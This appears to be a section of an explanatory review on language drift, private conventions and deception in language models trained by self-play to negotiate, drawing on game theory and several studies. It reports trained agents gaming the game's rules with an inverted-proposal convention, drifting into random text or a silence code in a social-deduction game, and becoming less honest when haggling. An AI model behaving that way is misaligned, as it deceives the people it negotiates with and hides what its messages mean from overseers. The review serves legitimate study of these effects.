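*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk between rational players. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver's decision affects both of them. The paper shows that messages can carry more information when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more alike.

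Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT economics course, gives a version that is easy to calculate. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount b. Exact reports can't work, because a sender whom the receiver believed would always add b. Vague reports can. Each message then covers a range of numbers, and each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, or senders near the boundary would do better by exaggerating. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so N different messages are possible only if

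2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.01, the sender can use seven distinct messages. With b = 0.1, only two are left, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Once b reaches 0.25, the sender can't convey anything.

In a strictly competitive game, any information that helped the sender would hurt the receiver by the same amount, so a rational receiver would do at least as well by ignoring it. Wolitzky notes that every equilibrium of such a game gives the players the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows. Shared interests make useful communication possible but don't guarantee it, because babbling is also an equilibrium in cooperative games. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the receiver has no reason to start listening.

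Competitive agents need not start writing gibberish. If the partner ignores a message, its wording doesn't affect the score, so training changes the wording only at random, and a model that starts in English might keep producing pleasantries. The theory also assumes that the receiver knows the sender's incentives and reacts rationally. If a language model instead tends to believe what it reads, its partner has a reason to lie. Incentives should therefore cause drift in meaning and truthfulness. Agents should share accurate details when they are rewarded with the sum of both scores, and become vaguer or less honest as their interests diverge.

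*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested the role of incentives with agents that started without a language. Two separate small networks, both updated during training, divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each network's values for the items were private. They could send each other strings of arbitrary symbols. Each also proposed a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. In the symbols-only condition, proposals were hidden from the partner, so a network had to accept without seeing the terms. The researchers trained the networks on about 64 million games, rewarding each with either its own score (selfish) or the sum of both scores (prosocial).

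The table compares the symbols-only condition with one in which the agents couldn't communicate. The scores are fractions of the highest possible joint score. The last two columns show how often a separate network correctly predicted an agent's private values from the symbols, where chance is 20%.

| Agents | Score with symbols | Score without communication | A's values guessed | B's values guessed |
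|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.77 | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.95 | 26% | 81% |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were, and proposed taking everything. With the prosocial agents, B described how much it valued the items, and A used this to find the best split. In one game, A initially claimed the only strawberry, which was worth 9 to A and 10 to B. B sent "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4", and A then dropped its claim.

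Agent A had nothing to report in that game and sent only a row of 3s each time. So an agent can repeat itself even when the pair communicates successfully, if that agent is the listener. This is another reason why Alice's repeated lines in the 2017 transcript don't show whether the bots had a code.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation seems necessary for language to emerge. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues disagreed in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). In a simpler game between a sender and a receiver, they varied how far the two sides' interests conflicted. Agents communicated more when they shared more interests, and standard learning methods produced some communication even when the agents partly competed. The researchers couldn't reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with the symbol channel. In the negotiation game, selfish agents learned to communicate after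 the researchers changed the rule for ending the game.

The rules of the game may partly explain why Cao and colleagues' selfish agents failed. If a partner has to accept a proposal without seeing it, an agent can promise one division and propose another, so the partner has little reason to listen. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, since a message can influence the receiver's choice and benefit only the sender.

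Both experiments tested whether agents can develop a language from nothing, but a language model already has one that its partner understands. The selfish agents' failure to invent a code is therefore weak evidence that selfish language models would lose English. It is better evidence about what their messages will contain, because both kinds of agent have the same incentive to withhold private values.

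### Failed conversations drop out

Liao and colleagues suggest another mechanism for the semi-competitive game. Models that argue for too long tend to "go off the rails" and never agree. Those games score zero, so the filter removes them. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis separately.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose each message has a 5% risk of ruining the negotiation, for example by mentioning an item that isn't in the pool. Then 81% of four-message conversations survive, compared with 54% of twelve-message ones. If the two lengths are equally common at first, long conversations make up 40% of those that pass the filter. If the model reproduced the filtered mix exactly each round and the risk stayed at 5%, less than 2% of conversations would be long after ten rounds, even if the reward didn't depend on length. In practice, the effect should weaken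 as the model learns the rules and makes fewer mistakes.

Policy-gradient training also strongly discourages failure. Lewis and colleagues' imitators averaged about 5.5 points overall and 6.2 in completed deals. Relative to the overall average, a typical deal reinforces its words by 0.7 before the discount, while a failed negotiation penalizes its words by 5.5, about eight times as much. An agent can raise its average considerably just by avoiding whatever tends to come before a breakdown.

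Selection should make the form of messages drift towards wording that reliably closes deals. That wording will often be short and uniform, but in a cooperative game, a long message that lists every value may prevent more failures than it causes. Selection on wording should be weaker in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' haggling game than in Deal or No Deal, because a confusing message doesn't stop a haggling deal if the two prices are compatible. In Deal or No Deal, a confusing message can easily lead to two proposals that don't match.

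### Why a pretrained model might drift less

There are several reasons to expect a large language model to drift from ordinary English less than the 2017 networks did, but most of these reasons are conjecture.

The best-supported explanation is the starting point. In Jacob and colleagues' two-message game, a pair of agents that starts with good English provably keeps using it. Two copies of a modern language model start with much better English than networks that learned all their words from a few thousand bargaining dialogues. It is unclear how much the proof applies to real conversations, because each agent in it has only one adjustable number.

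Language models also use the same words for many other purposes, which might keep their meanings from drifting. Jacob and colleagues also proved a version of this. If one listener serves two speakers with different tasks, and starts out reading the words correctly more often than not, its meanings don't flip. In MiniRTS, executors trained on three variants of the game misread fewer instructions than those trained on one. But these listeners practised all their tasks throughout training. It's unclear whether the result applies to a language model that trains only on negotiation, because it doesn't practise its other uses of "mine" and "yours".

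One of Liao and colleagues' three hypotheses is that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to cooperation with itself. The number of games can't be the whole explanation, since their ten rounds of 500 games total 5,000, more than the 4,086 conversations in the published 2017 run. But the number of updates might explain it, since Lewis and colleagues adjusted the weights after every conversation, while Liao and colleagues did so only between rounds.

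Another of their hypotheses is that better language models are more robust to the bad effects of self-play. They also suggest that self-play with a pretrained model may resemble training with a population of partners, because the model has learned from text by many people and can imitate different personas. A varied population should make private codes less useful, but it doesn't guarantee a common language. When Cao and colleagues trained one prosocial agent with a community of ten, five of whom were prosocial, it used symbols differently with each of those five. The correlations between the pairs' symbol patterns ranged from about −0.23 to 0.27.

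Pretraining on human text is not enough by itself to prevent drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes pretrained dialogue agents that slowly lost grammar and meaning once training rewarded only task success, though they played a signalling game and a translation game, not a negotiation. If today's models drift less, it is probably because they learned more in pretraining, spend less time in reinforcement learning, or have added safeguards such as the KL penalty in the haggling study. Separating these explanations would require training a small network and a large language model by the same method on the same negotiation game, which no experiment has yet done.

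These reasons mostly concern the form and meaning of messages. They don't prevent lying, since a lie works only if the partner understands it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print one comparison in which Qwen3-8B wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries before and after joint self-play, although training had lowered the seller's average honesty rating.

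## Did the messages become shorter and more repetitive?

That depended on the reward. In the most direct test, Liao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's dialogues became shorter and more repetitive when the reward was the agent's own score, and much longer when it was the sum of both agents' scores. Later self-play studies that include a negotiation game mostly measured other things.

### Ten rounds with GPT-3.5

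Liao and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, now several generations old, because it was the most capable model the public could fine-tune at the time. They also tried two models with downloadable weights, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but these scored above zero too rarely to improve from the first round.

The main runs used no human dialogues and no examples of play in the prompt. In early trials, the model had copied the tactics in any examples it received. If the example players revealed their exact values, for instance, so did the model, whether or not that helped it. Without examples, the model could learn only from its own successful games.

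Training could not remove the messages altogether, because the program rejected any proposal that came before the first message. The model's prompt also included instructions to exchange a few messages before proposing a division and, in the semi-competitive game, to push back on suggestions that would leave it with too few points.

The researchers measured dialogue length and variety over 500 self-play games per round. They plotted the results as curves and gave no exact figures in the text.

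| Measure | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Average dialogue length | Shrank progressively | Grew substantially |
| Distinct words in 500 games | Trended downward | Held steady or grew |
| N-gram entropy | Fell | Stayed roughly constant |

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, such as "I'll take the". N-gram entropy is high when a model uses many different runs about equally often, and low when a few dominate. Suppose a model has four opening lines. If it uses each a quarter of the time, the entropy is 2 bits. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and the others 5% each, the entropy is only 0.85 bits. The model uses the same four lines in both cases, so a count of distinct words would miss the repetition.

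Entropy depends less directly on the amount of text than a word count does, so its fall is better evidence that the semi-competitive model was repeating itself. The cooperative model wrote much more, but its text was about as varied as before.

Liao and colleagues suggest that the cooperative dialogues grew because the reward encourages agents to share everything they know. They often saw models list their exact private values, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. A smaller part of the growth may have come from a drop in aborted games. The program aborted any game in which a model made five formatting errors in a row, which happened in 22% of the untrained model's cooperative games but only 1% of its semi-competitive ones. If the aborted games tended to be short, their disappearance would have raised the average length of cooperative dialogues.

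### Why the scores went up

Both models got much better at the game, regardless of how their dialogues changed. The researchers tested the models with copies of themselves and, in 1,175 games, with Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a bonus for every point. The last two rows of the table count efficient deals, in which no other split would give one player more without giving the other less.

| | Semi-competitive: before | After | Cooperative: before | After |
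|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Games with a deal, copy | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Games with a deal, people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Games with an efficient deal, copy | 2.2% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 89.6% |
| Games with an efficient deal, people | 8.9% | 49.0% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

Perfect play would average 7.5 points in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. In cooperative games with people, the score peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The 64.0% deal rate must come from a different round than that peak, since otherwise the average would be 18 points per deal, which is higher than the average for perfect play.

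Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to a higher rate of agreement rather than better tactics. Their main evidence is the correlation between the number of training rounds a model had completed and its score in each game. In the semi-competitive game with people, the correlation was 0.29 over all games but −0.04 when the researchers excluded games that ended without a deal. So more training led to more deals with people, but not better ones. When copies of a model played each other, the same exclusion lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34, so the models did learn to strike somewhat better deals with themselves, but this skill did not carry over to people.

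The share of deals that were efficient followed the same pattern. In the semi-competitive game with people, about 67% of deals were efficient before training (8.9 out of 13.3) and 64% after. Between copies of the model, the share rose from 32% to 48%. In the cooperative game, it rose from 85% to 98% between copies and from 50% to 59% with people. The shares from before training are based on few deals, but the results suggest that the researchers' explanation fits the semi-competitive game, where the dialogues became shorter, better than the cooperative game, where they became longer.

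The researchers think the models mainly learned to follow the rules. Before training, GPT-3.5 made formatting errors in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones, and it often invented items or changed its own values mid-conversation. After training, formatting errors occurred in less than 1% of games.

### Was the shorter talk worse?

The shorter messages probably did not hinder agreement. The semi-competitive model closed nearly six times as many deals with people after training as before, so people evidently understood it. Some of the dropped words may have been about hats that didn't exist, in which case losing them did no harm. Liao and colleagues conclude that models may not need very diverse communication to score well in this game.

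The longer messages may have done more harm, since some deals failed because people hadn't read the messages to the end. Liao and colleagues don't say in which game this happened, but it was more likely the cooperative one. The trained model reached a deal with its copy in over 90% of games under both rewards, but with people it did so in only 64.0% of cooperative games, compared with 76.5% of semi-competitive ones. Self-play gives an agent little reason to be brief for its reader's sake, because its copy reads every message in full.

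Short messages could still have lowered scores. About a third of the semi-competitive deals with people were inefficient, and a longer exchange about what each side wanted might have improved them. The researchers didn't test this, for instance by requiring a longer dialogue before a trained model could propose a deal.

Human dialogues are also a doubtful standard for how long a negotiation should be. Liao and colleagues found that paying workers a bonus only for a perfect score, as in the original Deal or No Deal data collection, encouraged them to finish games as fast as possible, because they earned more by playing many games than by playing well.

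In a side experiment, GPT-3.5 was first fine-tuned on 300 successful human games from that dataset and then went through three rounds of semi-competitive self-play. Its score with people rose from 4.8 to 5.7 after two rounds and slipped to 5.5 after the third. When the starting dialogues came from GPT-4 instead, the score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then dropped to 3.6. Dialogue lengths were not reported for these runs, so it is unclear whether starting from human dialogues slows the shortening.

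### Private reasoning can collapse separately

A model that writes out private reasoning before each message can cut the reasoning without shortening the message.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a policy-gradient method to train several models, including Qwen3-4B, on three strictly competitive games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources. Training always used self-play, with the latest version of the model playing both sides. In runs with plain REINFORCE, the models largely stopped reasoning within about 200 training steps. Their output fell from roughly 2,000 characters to almost nothing, such as a bare "bet", and their accuracy on mathematics problems dropped from 35% to 12%. The researchers call this "thinking collapse".

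Subtracting each role's average reward from the rewards it received kept the messages from becoming shorter. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first player then averages +0.2 and the second −0.2. Without a correction, training on average reinforces whatever the first player writes and discourages whatever the second player writes, however well either of them plays. The subtraction removes this bias. With it, outputs stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

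In the corrected runs, games lengthened from 1.7 moves before training to 9.6 after 400 steps. Reasoning per move first fell from 4,061 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,609 at step 128, then rose to 2,032. Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning as increasing, which is true only from step 128 onwards. These figures are averages over games. The researchers didn't measure the negotiation messages separately, so thinking collapse is not evidence that the messages got shorter.

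### Uniform results are not uniform wording

*Breaking the Impasse* warns that language agents in self-play often "converge to homogenized behaviors". The main measure behind this warning, match entropy, tracks how varied the game results are, not how varied the messages are. It is 0 if every game ends the same way and 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common. Two agents could draw every game while varying their language, so low match entropy doesn't show that their messages were repetitive. For the resource-trading game, the paper also plots game length, which grew during training, but not message length.

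Once every game ends the same way, each reward equals the average, so there is nothing left to reinforce. This should also stop most changes in wording, so the agent keeps its existing verbal habits.

*Breaking the Impasse* addresses this by changing the average against which training compares each game. When results become too uniform, training compares the most common result with the highest average reward so far and the rarer results with the lowest, so it reinforces an unusual win more strongly. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way won 31.9% of its trading games against three commercial models, compared with 17.3% when trained with the method of Liu and colleagues.

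The paper does include one measure of the agents' text. The researchers used a separate model to convert each action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Agents trained with the new method produced less similar actions than those trained with older methods. However, the comparison averages over three games, one of which requires players to trick each other into saying a secret word, and the paper's text doesn't report how similar the actions were before training. The comparison therefore can't show whether self-play made negotiation messages more repetitive.

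One printed example shows how much an agent's reasoning can differ from its message. The agent considers an offer of three wood for two ore. It works out in five numbered steps that the wood is worth 36 to it and the ore 80, then decides to accept anyway. The other player sees only the sentence "I accept the offer proposed by Player 0".

Outside negotiation, reinforcement learning often makes a model's word choices more predictable. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied models that wrote coding problems and then solved them. During training, the models concentrated their probability on fewer possible next words. The narrowing was slower when the researchers turned off training for the problem-writing role, perhaps because the model then received fewer updates. Earlier studies had found the same narrowing in reinforcement learning without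 self-play, so a negotiator could become repetitive without developing private conventions with its copy.

### Messages can lengthen without any training

In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) improved negotiators by changing their prompts without updating their weights. A buyer and a seller haggled over a balloon, with the seller opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, a third model acting as critic gave three suggestions to one player, which then played again with the suggestions and all its past games in its prompt. The other player was always GPT-3.5 and started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

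Over five rounds, the replies of GPT-4 and of Claude-v1.3, an early Anthropic model, grew steadily longer. An example with a smaller Claude model shows why. In the first game, the seller turned down an offer of $10 with "No, that price is too low." The critic advised the seller to stress that the balloon was rare and special. In the next game, the seller answered the same offer by calling the balloon one of a kind and "handcrafted by expert artisans", and sold it for $17 instead of $16.

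This shows that haggling for one's own gain does not by itself make messages shorter, though it isn't message drift, because no weights changed. The messages grew longer because the critic advised adding selling points. The player's prompt also kept past failures, whereas the filter used by Liao and colleagues discarded them.

Longer messages didn't clearly improve results. Claude-v1.3 wrote more than GPT-4 but got worse prices and fewer deals. Fu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used its words more strategically, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length. For sellers in general, higher prices came with a greater risk of no deal.

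### A training formula can change length by accident

Even if the reward ignores length, the way a training method averages over words can favour short or long text. Suppose two successful attempts both have a training score of +1, and one is 50 words long and the other 200. GRPO in its original form divides each attempt's score by its length, so each word gets a push of

1 / 50 = 0.02 in the short attempt, and 1 / 200 = 0.005 in the long one.

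The short attempt's words therefore get four times as much reinforcement. If both attempts fail and score −1, each word gets a push of −0.02 in the short attempt and −0.005 in the long one, so the long failure is penalised less per word. Successes push the model towards shorter answers, while failures push it towards longer ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept getting longer during training.

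According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a high success rate makes responses shorter and a low one makes them longer. The effect is usually modest in GRPO, because the effects of successes and failures roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a related method. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote much longer responses when it was wrong than when it was right. These results come from training models to answer problems, not to negotiate. If they carry over, training would tend to lengthen a negotiator's messages while it fails most of its games, then shorten them once it succeeds in nearly all of them.

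A similar bias can't explain why GPT-3.5's dialogues shrank in one game and grew in the cooperative one. Filtered behaviour cloning trains only on successful dialogues. If OpenAI's fine-tuning service also averages the loss over the length of each dialogue, words in short dialogues would have counted for more, but this would have applied to both games.

One remedy is to divide by the total number of words in all the attempts. In the example above, every word gets a weight of 1 / 250 = 0.004, whichever attempt it belongs to. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) used this version to train Qwen3-14B on moral dilemmas. Two copies with opposing aims, such as protecting a patient's confidentiality and freeing an innocent prisoner, had up to seven rounds to agree on a course of action. Only one copy learned directly, but the researchers kept replacing its frozen partner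 with the learner's current version. Another model scored the agreed solution from 0 to 5, and failure to agree scored 0.

During training, the average number of rounds needed to reach agreement fell from about 2.3 to 1.9, while the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%. The corrected formula rules out division by each dialogue's length as the cause. But fewer rounds don't necessarily mean shorter messages, since each round can contain longer ones. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also caution that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise.

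Self-play may not have been the main cause either. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-14B towards the same objective on ordinary open-ended questions, with no partner or negotiation. In the final tests, with each model choosing its most likely words, the untrained model took 2.13 rounds on average, the model trained without a partner 1.73, and the model trained to negotiate 1.60. Training without negotiation thus produced about three quarters of the reduction seen with negotiation training.

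## Did trained copies abandon English or invent private conventions?

In the clearest case from bargaining, a trained GPT-3.5 negotiator kept writing English but changed what its formal proposals meant. As a result, it could make deals with its own copy and hardly any other negotiator. Language models have also begun to produce random text during reward training, but the documented examples come from other tasks.

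### Proposals that meant the opposite

Liao and colleagues trained a model on a strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, where a player's reward is its own score minus the other player's. The model learned to fill in its final proposal with the items the other player should receive instead of its own share.

Suppose the pool holds 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls, and the players agree in conversation that A gets the balls and B gets the rest. The program accepts the deal only if the two entries add up to the pool. The table lists each entry in the order books, hats, balls.

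| How A enters the deal | How B enters it | A's entry | B's entry | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | Normally | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 3 | Deal |
| Inverted | Inverted | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | Deal |
| Inverted | Normally | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 | No deal |
| Normally | Inverted | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 6 | No deal |

If both copies invert their entries, the entries still match. If only one does, both enter the same share, and the two entries add up to the pool only if the players agreed to split every type of item in half.

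The inversion also makes the player who did worse in the conversation win the game, because the program scores each player on the items that player entered. With the players' values from the worked example in the first section, normal entries give A a reward of −4. With inverted entries, A receives the books and the hat for 4 points and B receives three balls, which are worth nothing to it, so A's reward is +4. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, so swapping the shares always reverses the sign of both rewards.

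Liao and colleagues blame a shortage of rewarded games. Few of the early games ended in a valid agreement, and in a strictly competitive game a deal can give only one player a positive reward. The researchers had already loosened the filter to keep agreements in which both players got zero. With so few dialogues to imitate, a few accidental deals can shape the next round. If 5 of 20 surviving dialogues came from pairs in which both players inverted their entries, a quarter of the training examples would contain the inversion.

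That explains how the inversion could start, but not fully why it became the norm. As long as most entries are normal, an inverted entry usually fails to match, so inverted entries should become rarer. Two possible explanations remain untested. Chance could have pushed the share of inverted entries past half in a small sample. The reversed rewards may also have helped, since an inverting player can win by making a generous offer, which is easy to accept.

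The researchers conclude that this kind of training is safe to rely on only when the initial model already has a good chance of succeeding in the intended way. They suspect it works best when rewards vary continuously, so that a near miss still earns some reward.

The sentences stayed in English, but a formal move consisting of three numbers changed meaning. A check of the wording would not have caught this change, which counts as drift in meaning without drift in form under the definitions used here.

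### Deals with copies and deals with people

The strictly competitive model appeared to improve during training because it reached agreement with its own copy more often. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time. Untrained GPT-3.5 had failed with people in 87% of semi-competitive games, so training may have made the model worse at reaching agreement with people, though the two figures come from games with different reward rules.

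Liao and colleagues also ran 100 games between the model from each training round and GPT-4, and found no significant improvement. GPT-4 doesn't skim long messages as people do, so careless reading can't explain the failure.

Cross-play, the general test for private conventions, also showed gaps under the other two rewards. After training, the semi-competitive model reached a deal in 96.4% of games with its copy and 76.5% of games with people. The cooperative model reached a deal in 91.0% of games with its copy and 64.0% of games with people.

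A fully inverted convention would have ruined nearly every game with a person, so these gaps of 20 and 27 points are far too small to indicate one. However, the gaps appeared during training. Before training, GPT-3.5 closed more deals with people than with its copy under both rewards. In the cooperative game, people had guided the untrained model past its mistakes, for instance by suggesting which items to propose, while two copies tended to compound each other's errors.

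Liao and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to human error. In the semi-competitive game, the gap may need little further explanation, because the 76.5% deal rate is close to the 80.1% that pairs of people reached in dialogues Facebook collected in 2017, under somewhat different rules and pay.

The cooperative gap is harder to dismiss. Both players in the cooperative game earn the same total, so neither gains by holding out for a better share. The failures must come from unread messages, wrong entries, mistakes by the model, or wording that two copies understand but a person doesn't. Games between the cooperative model and GPT-4 would have helped separate these causes, but Liao and colleagues report such games only for the strictly competitive model.

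Another useful test would pair models from separate training runs. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on reasoning tasks where a program checks the answers, reinforcement learning changed models' language more than supervised fine-tuning did when the task was new to the base model. Models with the same starting point and task but different random seeds also became less legible to each other. So negotiators from separate runs might understand each other poorly even if neither had developed a code with its own copy.

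Cross-play scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to language. In *Breaking the Impasse*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played a resource-trading game against itself. Under the older training methods, its self-play reward rose while its win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, fell sharply. Because of this decline, the researchers used the best earlier checkpoints of those methods in their main comparison.

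Wins and losses cancel out in that game, so the rising reward probably comes from fewer penalties for badly formatted moves. Trades go through explicit offers with a fixed meaning, so the win rate could have fallen without Gemini misunderstanding anything. More likely, the trained model learned to follow the rules and then settled into a weak strategy that its copy never exploited.

### Random text and silence in a game of finding the imposter

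The best-described case of a language model abandoning English comes from a game of social deduction, not bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a text version of Among Us. Four crewmates do chores in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, each surviving player sends two messages of up to 20 tokens, and then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or finishing their chores.

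The researchers used RWKV, a small language model (1.5 billion parameters). Besides rewarding wins, they trained crewmates to predict the imposter after each message and rewarded speakers for improving the other crewmates' predictions. For example, if three crewmates put probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 on the true imposter before a message and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, their total rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6.

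When the KL penalty was too weak, all the models trained with reinforcement learning abandoned natural language after a few iterations. They produced random tokens during discussions and stopped improving at the game.

That last detail suggests a breakdown in training rather than an efficient code. Random text can appear even when a model has no partner to share a code with. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes agents trained with GRPO to answer questions by searching for information. Past a certain point, their output turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, and later into endless repetition. The paper attributes this to training that kept pushing the model away from fluent but wrong answers, with too few successes to keep it near coherent language. A negotiator that fails most of its games could face the same pressure.

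Sarkar and colleagues also found conventions that helped the team, at least for a while. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking and sent only line breaks. The imposter was then the only player talking, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. In other cases, the crewmates stayed in the starting room, where they could witness any murder or vote out whoever left. These strategies won nearly every game in the first iteration of self-play, when the imposter was a fixed opponent that hadn't learned to respond to them.

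Unlike the random text, this silence carried information. The convention would fail as soon as the imposter learned to keep quiet or one honest crewmate spoke. The researchers used the second weakness as a remedy by keeping one crewmate frozen, so that it never picked up the convention. If the frozen crewmate and the imposter both talk, voting for a speaker identifies the imposter only half the time.

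The third problem was that the model produced action tokens in discussions, where it should have been writing sentences. Each action in the game, such as walking north, corresponded to a single token, and reinforcement learning made the useful ones more probable, even in discussions. To counter this, the researchers also trained the model to predict what it would observe next in the game, which kept it practising on ordinary text.

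The final agents, trained with a carefully tuned KL penalty, one frozen crewmate and the prediction task, held discussions in English. They often accused a player by name or described what they had seen. Their language was sometimes odd. In one printed discussion, Player Red says, "I am Player Orange."

The agents also played much better than the untrained models, which won fewer than 20% of games. Agents trained with the full method won about twice as often as those trained by reinforcement learning without the extra training in listening and speaking. After several rounds against imposters that adapted to them, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% across runs.

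Those results show that the agents could play well while using English, but they don't measure how much each remedy helped. Sarkar and colleagues describe the failures but don't say how often they occurred or how weak the penalty was when the text broke down. Their RWKV model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger model might not break down as easily.

### Have any later bargaining models left English?

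Four searches of preprints posted since 2025 found no run in which a language model trained to divide items or haggle over a price stopped writing readable English. The searches could have missed such runs, because they didn't cover news reports, forums or unpublished work, and researchers may restart a collapsed run without writing about it.

The nearest case comes from Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate alliances while competing for territory. Yan, Yu and colleagues studied a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model was trained by GRPO for 25 steps with no KL penalty. They don't describe the other six players as copies of the model that were also being trained, so this may not be self-play.

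The researchers had a second language model read the transcripts. They looked for patterns that changed during training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Two patterns it flagged as increasing were garbled text and diplomacy in languages other than English, such as French and Italian.

The evidence for both is weak. Volunteers looked at pairs of short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training, first without help and then with a description of one pattern. Their accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, to 29%, when they were told that garbled text increased, and by 28 points, to 20%, when they were told about foreign languages. Each figure is based on only five pairs of excerpts, and several of the pairs used to test for foreign languages contained none. The study therefore doesn't establish that either pattern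 became common.

Other changes were easier to see and stayed within ordinary language. The model increasingly adopted an imperial persona, using royal titles and talking grandly of empire. Knowing about this pattern raised the volunteers' accuracy by 35 percentage points, to 83%. The model also began to send duplicate messages, probably because the reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases. It then started to duplicate entries in its private diary, although these were not rewarded. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar action.

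Self-play on a simpler bargaining game mainly changed the offers. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents exchanged one message each and then proposed how to split some coins. The coins' value to each agent depended partly on its private rock-paper-scissors hand. With standard multi-agent reinforcement learning, several open models became greedy and earned less than they could have by cooperating.

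That game offers less opportunity for private conventions to develop than Deal or No Deal does. The two proposals don't have to match, because the program reduces the claims proportionally if they total more than the number of coins. If both players claim all 10 coins, each gets 5. The players also see each other's hands and proposals after every round, so they can check what a message meant. In part of their training, Piche and colleagues sometimes paired the agent with older versions of itself to make its strategy more robust, which should also discourage codes that only the latest version understands.

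Haggling leaves even less room for copies to agree secretly on what a proposal means. In the game used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the two prices alone decide whether there is a deal. Two copies could still use phrases as private signals about their limits, and detecting that would require cross-play or comparing the phrases with the limits.

The messages printed in *Breaking the Impasse* are readable too, although training there used no KL penalty. In one game, two players had to split $2.00. When its partner offered one cent, the trained agent refused in plain English, revealing that the offer "violates my secret instructions to receive at least $1.60".

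## Did training make the negotiators more deceptive?

Training mostly made the negotiators more deceptive, according to the language models that judged them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to haggle and rewarded it only for its share of the surplus. Honesty ratings fell in every run for trained sellers and in all but one for trained buyers. They fell most when one side learned against a frozen partner, so the effect doesn't require self-play. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 wrote fewer false or inconsistent messages after self-play, but they counted honest mistakes together with lies.

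### Who knows what

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used four versions of the haggling game, which differ in what each side knows.

| Version | Buyer knows seller's limit | Seller knows buyer's limit | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Only the seller informed | No | Yes | Seller's honesty, buyer's credulity |
| Only the buyer informed | Yes | No | Buyer's honesty, seller's credulity |
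| Neither informed | No | No | Honesty and credulity of both |

In the experiments' rice scenario, an uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, and an uninformed seller knows only that the buyer's limit is between $2.10 and $3.00. The seller's limit is never above the buyer's, so there is always a price that suits both.

The main judge was GPT-5.2, which read each transcript along with both players' true limits. It rated honesty on the 0-to-4 scale described in the first section, where 0 is an outright lie and 2 is keeping quiet without misleading. On the credulity scale, which also runs from 0 to 4, a player at 0 ignores or questions everything the other side says, one at 2 weighs claims critically, and one at 4 trusts the other side even when that harms its own interests. The researchers say that words like "lying" are metaphors here and don't imply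 real intentions.

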